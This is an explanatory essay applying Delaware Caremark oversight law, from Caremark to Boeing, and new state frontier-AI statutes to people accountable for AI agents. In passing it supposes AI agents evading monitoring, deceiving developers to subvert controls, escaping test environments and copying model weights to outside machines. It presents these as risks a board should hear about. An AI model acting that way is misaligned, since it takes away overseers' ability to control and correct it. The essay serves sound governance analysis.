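# What a person must know to be responsible for an AI system: lessons from the Caremark oversight cases

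## The legal duty to be informed, and why a named person may still know nothing

The duty of oversight, or Caremark duty, requires a company's directors and officers to try in good faith to be informed of its central risks and to respond when warnings reach them. It is part of Delaware corporate law, which governs the boards of a large share of big American companies, and is named after Chancellor William Allen's opinion in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Judges developed it in cases about kickbacks, money laundering and contaminated food. Companies now face a closely related problem with AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Somebody has to answer for what an agent does, and companies and laws increasingly name a director, an officer or an operator, here called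 the accountable person.

A person can be named as responsible for an AI system without knowing what it is doing. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent issue refunds and names its head of customer operations as the person responsible. She gets a monthly report showing how many tickets the agent closed and its average handling time. In March the agent starts refunding accounts that never bought anything. Neither figure gets worse (handling time may even improve), and she learns of the problem in June from the finance department. She could have switched the agent off at any time in those three months, but she had no reason to because the report didn't count refunds with no matching purchase. Responsibility is nominal when the person who holds it lacks the information or the power to affect the outcome, and she lacked the information.

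### When ignorance excuses

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides the knowledge condition into awareness of what one is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and the alternatives, though philosophers dispute whether all four are necessary. In its example, John presses a wall button in a gym, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had full control of his finger but didn't know what the button did, and that seems to excuse him.

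John's ignorance no longer excuses him if it is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread or walked past a sign that explained what the button did. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission by which a person brings about their own later ignorance. Most philosophers hold that such culpable ignorance does not fully excuse. On this view, John is to blame for the broken arm because he was to blame for not finding out what the button did.

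A harder question is when failing to find out is itself blameworthy. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views. Volitionists hold that people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they ought to inform themselves better. Attributionists hold that they are culpable whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. If the head of customer operations thought of asking for a sample of refunds and decided she would rather not see it, both volitionists and attributionists would blame her. If the idea never occurred to her, volitionists can blame her only if she knowingly neglected, at some earlier point, to learn what her job required, and she may never have done so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how this regress to earlier choices threatens to excuse many people whom common sense would blame.

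All of this assumes that the person could have found out. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), looks at people who could not, or who had little power to act on what they knew. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

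Her clearest case of missing information is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and was draining cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. The automated system had the correct reading all along and had used it to trigger the shutdown, but nobody had designed a way to show it to the operators. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

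Elish finds the same pattern in newer machines. US aviation rules have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and they still do, though software now does most of the flying. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber's set-up disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the local police chief was suggesting that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. (The driver may also have been watching a television programme, so this is not a case of pure scapegoating.)

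She discusses public blame and leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample to any simple link between ignorance and blame. The technicians who ran the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, had almost no way of knowing that it had malfunctioned, yet the blame went to the manufacturer. She attributes this partly to timing, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already located the fault.

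The operators at Three Mile Island could not have fitted a water gauge at four in the morning, but the plant's managers could have ordered one at any time in the preceding months. The power to obtain missing information separates someone who deserves the blame from someone who merely takes it. Company law is a good source of guidance because directors nearly always have that power.

### How a shareholder sues a board

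Shareholders elect a board of directors, which has legal authority to manage the company or direct its management. The board appoints officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, who run the business day to day. Directors and officers both owe the company a duty of care, which roughly means informing themselves and paying attention, and a duty of loyalty, which means acting in its interest.

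When a board's neglect costs the company money, the legal claim belongs to the company. But the board normally decides whether the company sues, and few boards would vote to sue their own members. Delaware law therefore allows derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, usually against its directors, and any recovery goes to the company.

A derivative suit takes a decision away from the directors, so courts restrict it. The shareholder must either ask the board to sue and show that it wrongly refused, or show that asking would have been futile because too many directors could not consider the request impartially. Oversight plaintiffs usually take the second route, known as demand futility. In *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted a single three-part test for it. The judge considers whether each director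 gained a material personal benefit from the alleged wrong, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. If fewer than half the directors are compromised in one of these ways, the judge dismisses the case.

Directors who failed to oversee something rarely profited from the failure, so oversight cases depend on how likely the directors are to be held liable. To decide whether a case may begin, the judge has to assess whether the directors would probably lose it, before anyone has questioned a witness. The judge works only from the complaint and the documents it relies on. The complaint must give particular facts, not general accusations, but the judge takes those facts as true for the moment and draws reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour. Most oversight cases are therefore won or lost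 on the complaint alone, and many of the famous opinions describe allegations that nobody ever proved.

A company's charter can make its directors even harder to hold liable. Since 1986 Delaware has let companies put a clause in the charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. Under section 102(b)(7), part of the Delaware Code's *Contents of certificate of incorporation* (2024), the clause cannot protect a director who was disloyal, did not act in good faith, knowingly broke the law or took an improper personal benefit. With such a clause, a grossly negligent director can owe nothing, while one who acted in bad faith can owe the company its entire loss. The Delaware Supreme Court also held in *Zuckerberg* that a claim of carelessness that the charter already bars does not make demand futile.

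Officers have less protection than directors. The clause may cover them too, but not in a suit by the company or on its behalf, so it never protects them in a derivative suit. This matters for AI because the accountable person will often be an officer, and the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers owe their own duty of oversight.

The shareholder needs particular facts before any court has made the company disclose anything. These usually come from a books-and-records request under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which gives shareholders a right to inspect board documents. A shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show a "credible basis" for suspecting it. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Holmes, Crough and Lyons, 2025) describes a July 2025 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court called this the lowest possible burden of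 proof in Delaware law. Pending antitrust suits and investigations against Amazon were enough to meet it. In March 2026, the same court held by three votes to two that judges may also weigh anonymous sources, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Bright Line Rules in Section 220 Books* (2026).

However, an amendment of March 2025 now limits what shareholders can see by default to formal records. These include minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board in connection with its actions, annual financial statements and directors' independence questionnaires, according to Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025). To get emails, a shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are necessary. If the company never kept proper minutes, a court may order it to produce their "functional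 equivalent". Everything the company hands over also counts as part of any later complaint, as Holmes and colleagues point out, so a plaintiff can no longer quote one damning line and leave out its context.

A board's minutes are evidence of whether it discussed a risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a fatal listeria outbreak at an ice-cream maker, the shareholder relied on minutes that showed no regular discussion of food safety, according to Weinstein, de Wied and Richter's *Caremark Liability for Regulatory Compliance Oversight*. If a warning about an AI agent stays in an engineering team's chat channel, it neither informs the board nor shows that the board tried to be informed.

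### Caremark: a duty announced in a case the directors won

Caremark International provided infusion therapy, growth hormone treatment and other care outside hospitals. It had about 7,000 employees, ninety branches and decentralised management. A substantial part of its revenue came from insurers and from the public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid. Federal law forbids paying anyone to refer Medicare or Medicaid patients. Caremark had contracts with doctors for consulting, research and monitoring patients. The law did not prohibit such contracts, but some of the doctors also prescribed or recommended Caremark's products, so it was hard to tell whether a payment was a fee for their work or a kickback.

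Federal investigators opened an inquiry into Caremark's business in August 1991, when Baxter still owned it. Three years later, a Minnesota grand jury indicted Caremark, alleging that a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone the company marketed. Caremark pleaded guilty to one count of mail fraud. It paid governments and private insurers about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors to recover that money for the company.

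The board had taken some steps to prevent violations. Lawyers reviewed the company's guide to contracts with doctors about once a year, and each edition prohibited payment for referrals. Regional officers had to approve each contract with a doctor. In February 1993 the outside auditor, Price Waterhouse, reported no material weakness in the company's controls, and that summer the company approved a new ethics manual and a confidential hotline. Lawyers had also told the directors that the contracts were lawful, though open to challenge. Allen found no evidence that the directors knew of any violation.

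Allen reached that view without a trial. The two sides had agreed to settle, and he had only to decide whether the terms were fair to the company and its absent shareholders. The plaintiffs had first asked the directors who were also officers to give up stock options, but the final terms left this out, and no director paid anything. Instead, the company promised a compliance committee of four directors, two of them from outside management, that would meet at least four times a year and report to the full board every six months on each part of the business. Allen called the benefits "very modest" and the claims "extremely weak", and approved the settlement. He also warned that his account of the facts did not deserve the weight given to findings after a trial.

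The founding opinion on oversight cleared the board, but it matters for its reasoning. Allen distinguished losses that follow from a board's decision from losses that follow from "unconsidered inaction". Under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if the directors reached it in good faith or by a rational process, however foolish the result looks afterwards. Inaction is harder to judge because there is no process to examine. The leading precedent, *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), held that without cause for suspicion directors had no duty to "install and operate a corporate system of espionage". On a broad reading, directors who arranged to hear nothing would never have a duty to look, because they would never have cause for suspicion.

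Allen rejected the broad reading. He thought the precedent meant only that directors may assume employees are honest until something suggests otherwise. He cited recent takeover cases in which the Delaware Supreme Court had taken the board's role very seriously, and federal sentencing guidelines from 1991 that raised penalties for corporate crime and gave companies strong reasons to run compliance programmes. His argument that applies most directly to AI is that directors cannot supervise a company without relevant and timely information about it. They must therefore try in good faith to see that the company has an information and reporting system, and must judge for themselves that it will give them what they need "in a timely manner as a matter of ordinary operations".

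He limited the duty in several ways. How much detail the system should provide is a matter of business judgment. No system will catch everything, and directors need not know every aspect of a large company's operations. Liability requires "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight", and his example was an utter failure even to try to have a reasonable system. He admitted that this test was demanding for plaintiffs but argued that an easier one would discourage qualified people from serving as directors.

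Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care, but charters can cancel liability for breaches of care. He acknowledged in his footnotes that any company with a Section 102(b)(7) clause might already have cancelled the money damages that gave the duty its force.

### Stone v. Ritter: two kinds of claim, both requiring bad faith

The Delaware Supreme Court closed the gap ten years later, in Justice Randy Holland's opinion in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). The case concerned AmSouth, a bank with about 600 branches in six south-eastern states. Two men had run a Ponzi scheme through custodial accounts at one of its Tennessee branches, drawing in more than forty investors. Federal law requires a bank to file a report when it suspects that money comes from crime. At least one employee suspected this in 2000, but the bank did not file its reports in time. The scheme came to light in March 2002,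 when the investors did not receive their monthly interest. AmSouth paid $50 million in fines and penalties. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, concluded that the bank's anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight".

The shareholders conceded that no warnings had reached the directors, but argued that the board had never set up a system that could have produced any. This was contradicted by a report that their own complaint relied on. KPMG, an independent consultant that regulators had made the bank hire, described an officer in charge of compliance with the reporting law, a compliance department of nineteen professionals and a committee overseeing suspicious activity. The compliance officer had presented to the board in each of the previous five years, and the board's audit committee reviewed the programme every quarter. The lower court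 had accepted that the controls were inadequate and that information was not reaching the board. Holland still upheld the dismissal, reasoning that the shareholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith".

His opinion divided oversight claims into two kinds, and courts have used that division since. In a reporting-system claim, the plaintiff alleges that the directors "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". In a red-flag claim, the plaintiff alleges that the board had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, typically by ignoring the warnings it produced. In both, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

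Delaware courts call this knowing disregard of a duty bad faith here, and treat it as worse than gross negligence. Holland reasoned that a director who acts in bad faith cannot be acting loyally, so a breach of the duty of oversight is a breach of the duty of loyalty, even if the director gained nothing by it. No charter clause can cancel liability for disloyalty. Directors can therefore still be liable for failures of oversight, but plaintiffs must prove bad faith, which is much harder to prove than gross negligence.

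Delaware law is close to the volitionist side of the philosophers' dispute about culpable ignorance. Directors who neglected their duty to inform themselves are liable only if they knew they were neglecting it. This rule is less forgiving in practice than it sounds, because boards don't record decisions to disregard their duties and judges therefore infer the knowledge from circumstances, especially how obvious the risk was and how completely the board ignored it.

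### A legal minimum, and a source of practice

*Caremark* and *Stone* set a minimum level of oversight, below which directors may be personally liable. That minimum can fall far short of good oversight. AmSouth's board, for example, met it with a compliance staff, a committee and a yearly presentation, even though the board wasn't getting the information it needed. A bank may be able to tolerate that for a while, but an AI agent that acts thousands of times a day can do a great deal of damage between annual presentations.

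The cases are useful to an accountable person in both respects, as long as the two are kept separate. As law, they bear on whether a court could hold a director or officer personally liable. But an operator further down the company owes no Caremark duty, and the cases' application to AI is still largely untested. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies the doctrine to AI systems that modify themselves, and argues that what matters is whether the board "ensured it would be told" about the risk. It acknowledges that no court has yet ruled that the board itself must be informed about the safety and controllability of such systems.

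The cases describe in unusual detail how news failed to reach the people in charge, so a case the directors won can teach as much about good practice as one they lost. These practical lessons do not define the legal duty. Sampling an agent's refunds every week may be sensible, but a director who fails to insist on it has not acted in bad faith for that reason alone. The head of customer operations would very probably not be found to have acted in bad faith, since she received regular reports and no warning ever reached her, but for three months she was not overseeing the agent.

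## Choosing the risks that must reach the top

An AI agent that handles thousands of refunds a day produces more records than anyone can read, so the accountable person has to decide in advance which risks she must hear about. Company directors have the same problem on a larger scale. Delaware judges expect a board to keep itself informed of "mission-critical" risks, a term that entered oversight law through a case about contaminated ice cream. These risks are so central to the company's business or legal compliance that directors cannot leave them entirely to managers.

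### What Blue Bell's managers knew and its directors didn't

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company with three plants, made almost nothing but ice cream. In early 2015 its products infected eight people with listeria, and three of them died. The company recalled everything it had sold, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders, one of whom sued. Chief Justice Leo Strine set out that shareholder's allegations for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019).

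In 2009, an inspector from the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) saw condensation dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The FDA came back ten months later and found ten violations, including another drip and a spider's web near the ingredients. The FDA gave both sets of findings to the chief executive. State inspectors found further problems over the next few years. The company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014.

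Almost none of this reached the board. An outside laboratory reported positive results from the Oklahoma plant on 20 and 24 January 2014. The board met on 29 January, and its minutes do not mention them. In April the directors discussed plant operations "briefly" and heard about a good report from the state environmental regulator. In September they heard that an outside sanitation audit "went well". They met again on 19 February 2015, the day a swab at the Texas plant tested positive, and did not discuss listeria. Managers raised the subject with the board only after Blue Bell began a limited recall four days later.

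So the directors did hear about food safety before the recall, but only when the news was good.

### Why obeying food regulations was not enough

The Court of Chancery had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, outside testing and government inspections, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The lower court concluded that the shareholder's real complaint was that the monitoring system had worked badly, which is not a ground for liability.

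The Supreme Court reversed because none of that monitoring went beyond management to the board. The board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to pass on important reports. The directors pointed out that the law already required Blue Bell to meet food-safety standards. Strine answered that such routine requirements "are not typically directed at the board". At best, obeying them showed that managers were doing what regulators asked.

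In their defence, the directors also cited their managers' regular briefings about "operational issues". Strine thought this argument would excuse almost any board, because managers probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting of every company.

He left boards free to design their own systems and did not ask whether a better one would have saved lives. He also cited an earlier suit over General Motors. Customers had died in that case too, but the shareholders lost because the company had a system for reporting risk to its board. So the deaths alone did not decide the Blue Bell case, though Weinstein and colleagues suggest that judges may be more willing to find a breach when life or health is at stake.

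Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" but gave no general definition of that phrase. His reasons were specific to Blue Bell: it made a single product, it depended on customers trusting that product to be safe, and food safety was one of its central compliance issues. At most companies, the critical risks are harder to identify. The court did not find the directors liable, but it let the shareholder go on to gather evidence.

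### A grave risk without a broken law

SolarWinds sold software for managing computer networks to customers that included the Pentagon. Russian hackers broke into the system the company used to build its main product and hid malicious code in the updates that customers installed. SolarWinds discovered the attack, which affected up to 18,000 customers, in December 2020, and its shares lost almost 40% of their value.

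Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), case number 2021-0940-SG, Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the suit. (The essay from Stanford Law School cites the case under a different name and number, which do not match the opinion.)

The facts in the complaint looked bad for the board. SolarWinds went public in October 2018, and the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months before the attack came to light. Two board committees were responsible for the subject. One heard a briefing from managers in February 2019 and tentatively scheduled a second discussion, which never took place. The company used the password "solarwinds123" from 2017 until at least November 2019, when an outsider emailed its IT team about it. The shareholders did not allege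 that anyone had told the board about the password.

Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity is mission critical for companies that provide online services, but he still dismissed the claim. He found no breach of positive law, meaning binding rules such as statutes and regulations. The Securities and Exchange Commission had issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks, and the New York Stock Exchange had published a guide for directors, but neither was a binding rule about how SolarWinds should protect its systems. Without such a rule, how much to spend on keeping criminals out is a matter of business risk, the risk that a lawful decision turns out badly, and courts leave those decisions to directors. Glasscock also doubted that the harm was closely enough connected to the board, since SolarWinds was the victim of a crime and had not committed one.

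He did not decide the case on that distinction, however. He left open whether the duty of oversight covers business risk at all, and said he could imagine an extreme case in which it might. He dismissed the claim because nothing in the complaint suggested bad faith. The committees were real, one of them had discussed the subject, and the directors did not know about the password. Glasscock thought that hearing nothing for 26 months should have concerned "a prudent director", but he classed this as a lapse of care, and the company's charter had removed liability for such lapses. The Delaware Supreme Court's short order in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023) affirmed the dismissal for the reasons he gave.

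The two boards knew roughly the same amount. SolarWinds differed from Blue Bell in that it had two committees and a single briefing, and had not broken a law. Those differences were enough to protect the directors, but Glasscock himself called the committees' performance "far from ideal", and it is a poor model for anyone responsible for an AI agent.

### On which side AI safety falls

The courts do not appear to have ruled on AI safety yet. Stanford Law School points out that *Marchand* involved physical danger and an established body of regulation, and that Delaware judges have not automatically extended its reasoning to software.

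If a developer's own AI agent breaks into another company's servers, a judge may find it easier to connect the harm to the board than in the SolarWinds hack, because the developer's system did the damage. If thieves steal a model and misuse it, the developer's position is closer to that of SolarWinds. In either case, a shareholder would have a much stronger claim if the company had broken a law.

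Most companies are still subject to little AI-specific law. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) describes the regulation as fractured and slow, with no minimum standard that would assure directors they had done enough. But three states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) came first. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and it places heavier duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It covers catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model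 must also have done one of these things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces these risks. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

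All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. Most kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The only kind that need not involve harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count.

New York and Illinois followed the same pattern. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) rewrote New York's RAISE Act with the same two thresholds and much of California's wording. It also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The resulting statute, the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect in January 2027.

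Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law uses the same computing threshold (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but it goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That duty and the framework duty start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law (Carahsoft, *IL AI Safety Measures Act*).

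| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
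| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Source | California Legislature | New York State Senate; Morrison Foerster | Davis Wright Tremaine; Carahsoft; Levi and colleagues |

For a board, the most important feature of SB 53 is that large developers must comply with their published frameworks and can be fined if they don't. This turns a once-voluntary safety promise into a legal duty. Weinstein and colleagues describe a similar case, a 2019 ruling in which the judge treated Facebook users' privacy as more than an ordinary business risk because the company had agreed with regulators to a decree that required specific protections.

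A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. The breach could matter far more than the fine, because shareholders could point to a violation of the law, which the SolarWinds plaintiffs lacked. They would still have to show that the directors acted in bad faith.

Stanford Law School therefore advises a company's top lawyer to present the safety of self-modifying AI to the board as a compliance and safety obligation, never as a business risk. The label alone would change little. The SolarWinds plaintiffs called cybersecurity mission critical and the judge agreed, but they still lost. However, directors who have read in a board paper that a particular law applies can hardly claim later that they didn't know.

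A developer could obey SB 53 and still repeat Blue Bell's mistake. It must publish its framework on a website and send incident reports and risk summaries to a state office. The law does not require managers to pass any of these documents on to the directors, though it does require them to tell the directors about complaints employees make through an internal channel.

### What the state laws leave to directors' judgment

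These laws require a developer to describe its approach and keep to it, but they do not set a level of safety, so a company can limit its obligations by promising little. It can also change its framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

Much of the harm an AI agent could do falls below the legal thresholds. An agent that wiped out $200 million worth of customers' data would not cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it, and a fall in the developer's share price does not count as damage. If an agent escaped from a test environment and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the agent used deception and catastrophic risk materially increased. California also requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, but the law's penalty clause covers only large ones.

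Companies that only use other developers' models are outside the frontier laws, but older laws, such as those on hacking, lending and employment, may still apply to what their agents do. Where no law applies, the risk is a business risk, and directors who handle it badly but honestly are unlikely to be liable. But the harm may be just as large, so an accountable person needs a broader test than the legal one.

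### A test for deciding what must reach the accountable person

Four questions cover most of what matters:

- How bad is the worst outcome that could realistically happen?
- Could anyone undo the damage after discovering it?
- Does a law require the company to prevent, measure or report it?
- Does the company's main business depend on it not happening?

Two of the criteria, legal duty and centrality to the business, come from the Delaware cases. Severity and reversibility matter more for AI agents than they did in the ice cream case, because an agent can act many times during the detection lag, the time between a harmful action and when the accountable person learns of it. A late report may still be useful if the damage is reversible.

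A risk should reach the accountable person if its worst outcome is severe and hard to undo, even if no law covers it. It should also reach her if a law covers it and the business depends on controlling it, even if each failure is small. For someone below board level, "the business" means the part she answers for. Refunds with no matching purchase would have been such a risk for the head of customer operations, since controlling refunds was part of her job and paying out money under false pretences is often against the law. A manager further down can look after the other risks, as long as the company has written down what would cause one to be passed up to the accountable person.

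It helps to describe each risk as an event that someone can count. "AI safety" is as vague a heading as "operations" was at Blue Bell, and a manager can report under it for years without mentioning any bad news.

Suppose a frontier developer uses AI agents internally to write training code and run experiments, and the agents have access to its unreleased models. In the worst case, an agent copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to outside machines, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. This risk should reach the board because the damage could be severe and permanent, state law requires the company's published framework to cover internal use, and the next product depends on the agents' work. The board should hear about attempts to evade monitoring, departures from the framework, and incidents that the company has reported to a state or decided not to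 report.

Most attempts to evade monitoring will do no harm, and many will not meet the legal definition of an incident. The board should still get a count of them and a description of the worst, because they can warn of later harm, as Blue Bell's positive swabs did. Blue Bell had evidence of listeria for about two years before health authorities linked its products to sick customers. Research managers can handle failed experiments and wasted computing time without reporting them to the board.

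**A bank's lending agent** might turn people down unlawfully. Federal law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and Akin Gump lists discriminatory credit decisions among the main AI risks in finance. The bank can reopen one application, though by then the applicant may have lost the house. But the same fault would affect every application the agent handles, and lending is central to the bank, so the board needs to know how approval rates differ by race and sex among otherwise similar applicants.

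That report is still needed even if an employee signs off each decision. California's privacy regulator has written rules for automated decisions. Where these rules apply, Akin Gump explains, a human reviewer counts only if they understand the output, analyse it independently alongside other information and have the authority to overrule it. An employee who approves whatever the agent recommends would not meet that standard.

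The agent might also make lawful loans to people who cannot repay them. A Delaware court would probably treat this as business risk. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and a court still dismissed an oversight suit against its directors. The bank's board should still hear about bad loans, because losses on that scale can destroy a bank and nobody can reverse them once borrowers default.

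A retailer's board would not normally need to oversee an AI agent that assigns shop staff to shifts. A bad rota annoys people and loses some sales, and a store manager can correct it the following week. Employment law still applies, for example limits on the hours teenagers may work, so the head of store operations should get a report of any breaches. The company might decide to escalate the matter if the same unlawful shift pattern appears in more than a few stores, or if somebody gives the agent permission to change pay records.

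A similar job can be mission critical at another company. Stanford Law School gives the example of a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. The company's whole business is delivering goods on time, and if the agent's changes leave no usable record, nobody may be able to work out why the lorries went to the wrong place. The directors should know that the agent can rewrite its own code, and whether a person approves the changes before they take effect.

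## Building the line of reporting

Once the accountable person has chosen which risks to monitor, somebody must have a duty to tell her about them. If she has to ask, she will mostly hear about problems she already suspects, and bad news may never reach her if managers decide what to send. Delaware judges have examined several boards that let managers decide what to report, most fully in the case of Boeing, whose software forced two airliners into fatal dives.

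### Boeing's directors and the 737 MAX

Boeing started work on the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. The plane's larger engines tended to tip its nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single outside sensor, which bad weather or a bird could easily disrupt. In October 2018, a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia and killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. Regulators grounded the fleet for twenty months, and by 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at more than $20 billion.

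Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn (2021) let the oversight claims proceed in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She based her account on the complaint and on company documents, more than 630,000 pages of which had been produced in response to a books-and-records request. The case settled before trial, so her account was never tested there.

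None of the board's five standing committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and none of their charters mentioned it. The audit committee was responsible for risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Each year it reviewed a company-wide list of the top risks, which did not emphasize aircraft safety either. Seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, the chief compliance officer gave the committee a risk update that did not list product safety as a compliance risk for the year.

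Aircraft safety was not a regular item on the full board's agenda. When the directors approved the MAX in August 2011, none of them asked how the larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there. They also gave the chief executive authority over the final specifications, so he never had to bring the design back to them. The board heard presentations on "Environment, Health & Safety", but these covered matters such as workplace safety.

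Boeing's managers decided what to tell the board and when. Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, sent directors a monthly summary that was mostly about business. He first wrote to them about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, in a half-page email in which he called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS. At about that time, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal crash every two to three years unless Boeing changed it, and Boeing's own analysis supported that estimate. Managers did not brief the board on that risk.

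Some employees' safety complaints reached Boeing's senior executives, but none reached the board of directors. Mid-level managers handled the cases of the company's internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, an experienced manager at the MAX factory wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing plane. The manager later told him that he had seen military operations shut down over lesser safety problems. The programme head replied that the military "isn't a profit making organization".

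### Why Zurn let the case proceed

The directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the plane's progress through FAA certification. They also pointed to factory visits and to slides that described safety as an "enduring value". Zurn answered that they had followed certification to track schedules and revenue. As in the Blue Bell case, managers could decide whether to report on a mission-critical risk, and what they did report was nearly all favourable. Zurn added that the structures Boeing lacked should not be read as a checklist.

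A reporting-system claim also requires evidence that the directors knew they were falling short, and Zurn drew that evidence from the directors' own words. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He reminded the lead director, David Calhoun, that at Medtronic, where both had served on the board, he had begun every board meeting with product safety. The email came too late to prove much about what the directors were thinking in 2018, but the Medtronic practice was older, and both men had seen it. Calhoun later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the fleet. Both statements were false, and Zurn inferred from them that Calhoun, at least, knew what the board should have done.

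The judge also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored a red flag, the Lion Air crash. They needed no reporting system to learn of it, because it was in the newspapers. Their first call about it was optional, and they kept no minutes. At the December meeting, the crash came up during a five-minute slot for legal matters. In February 2019 they formally put off any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished, and the second plane crashed two weeks later. Boeing's board created a permanent safety committee and a route for employees' complaints only later that year.

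### A committee that hardly met

Having a committee would not necessarily have protected Boeing's directors. In *Hughes v. Hu*, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster (2020) examined the conduct of directors at Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric-vehicle parts based in China and incorporated in Delaware. Kandi had an audit committee throughout the period he examined. In March 2014 the company admitted that its financial controls were weak, especially over deals with insiders and their relatives. One important customer belonged to the chief executive's son, and the accounts had recorded it under another name. Kandi promised to fix the problem, but three years later it announced that it would have to restate nearly three years of accounts.

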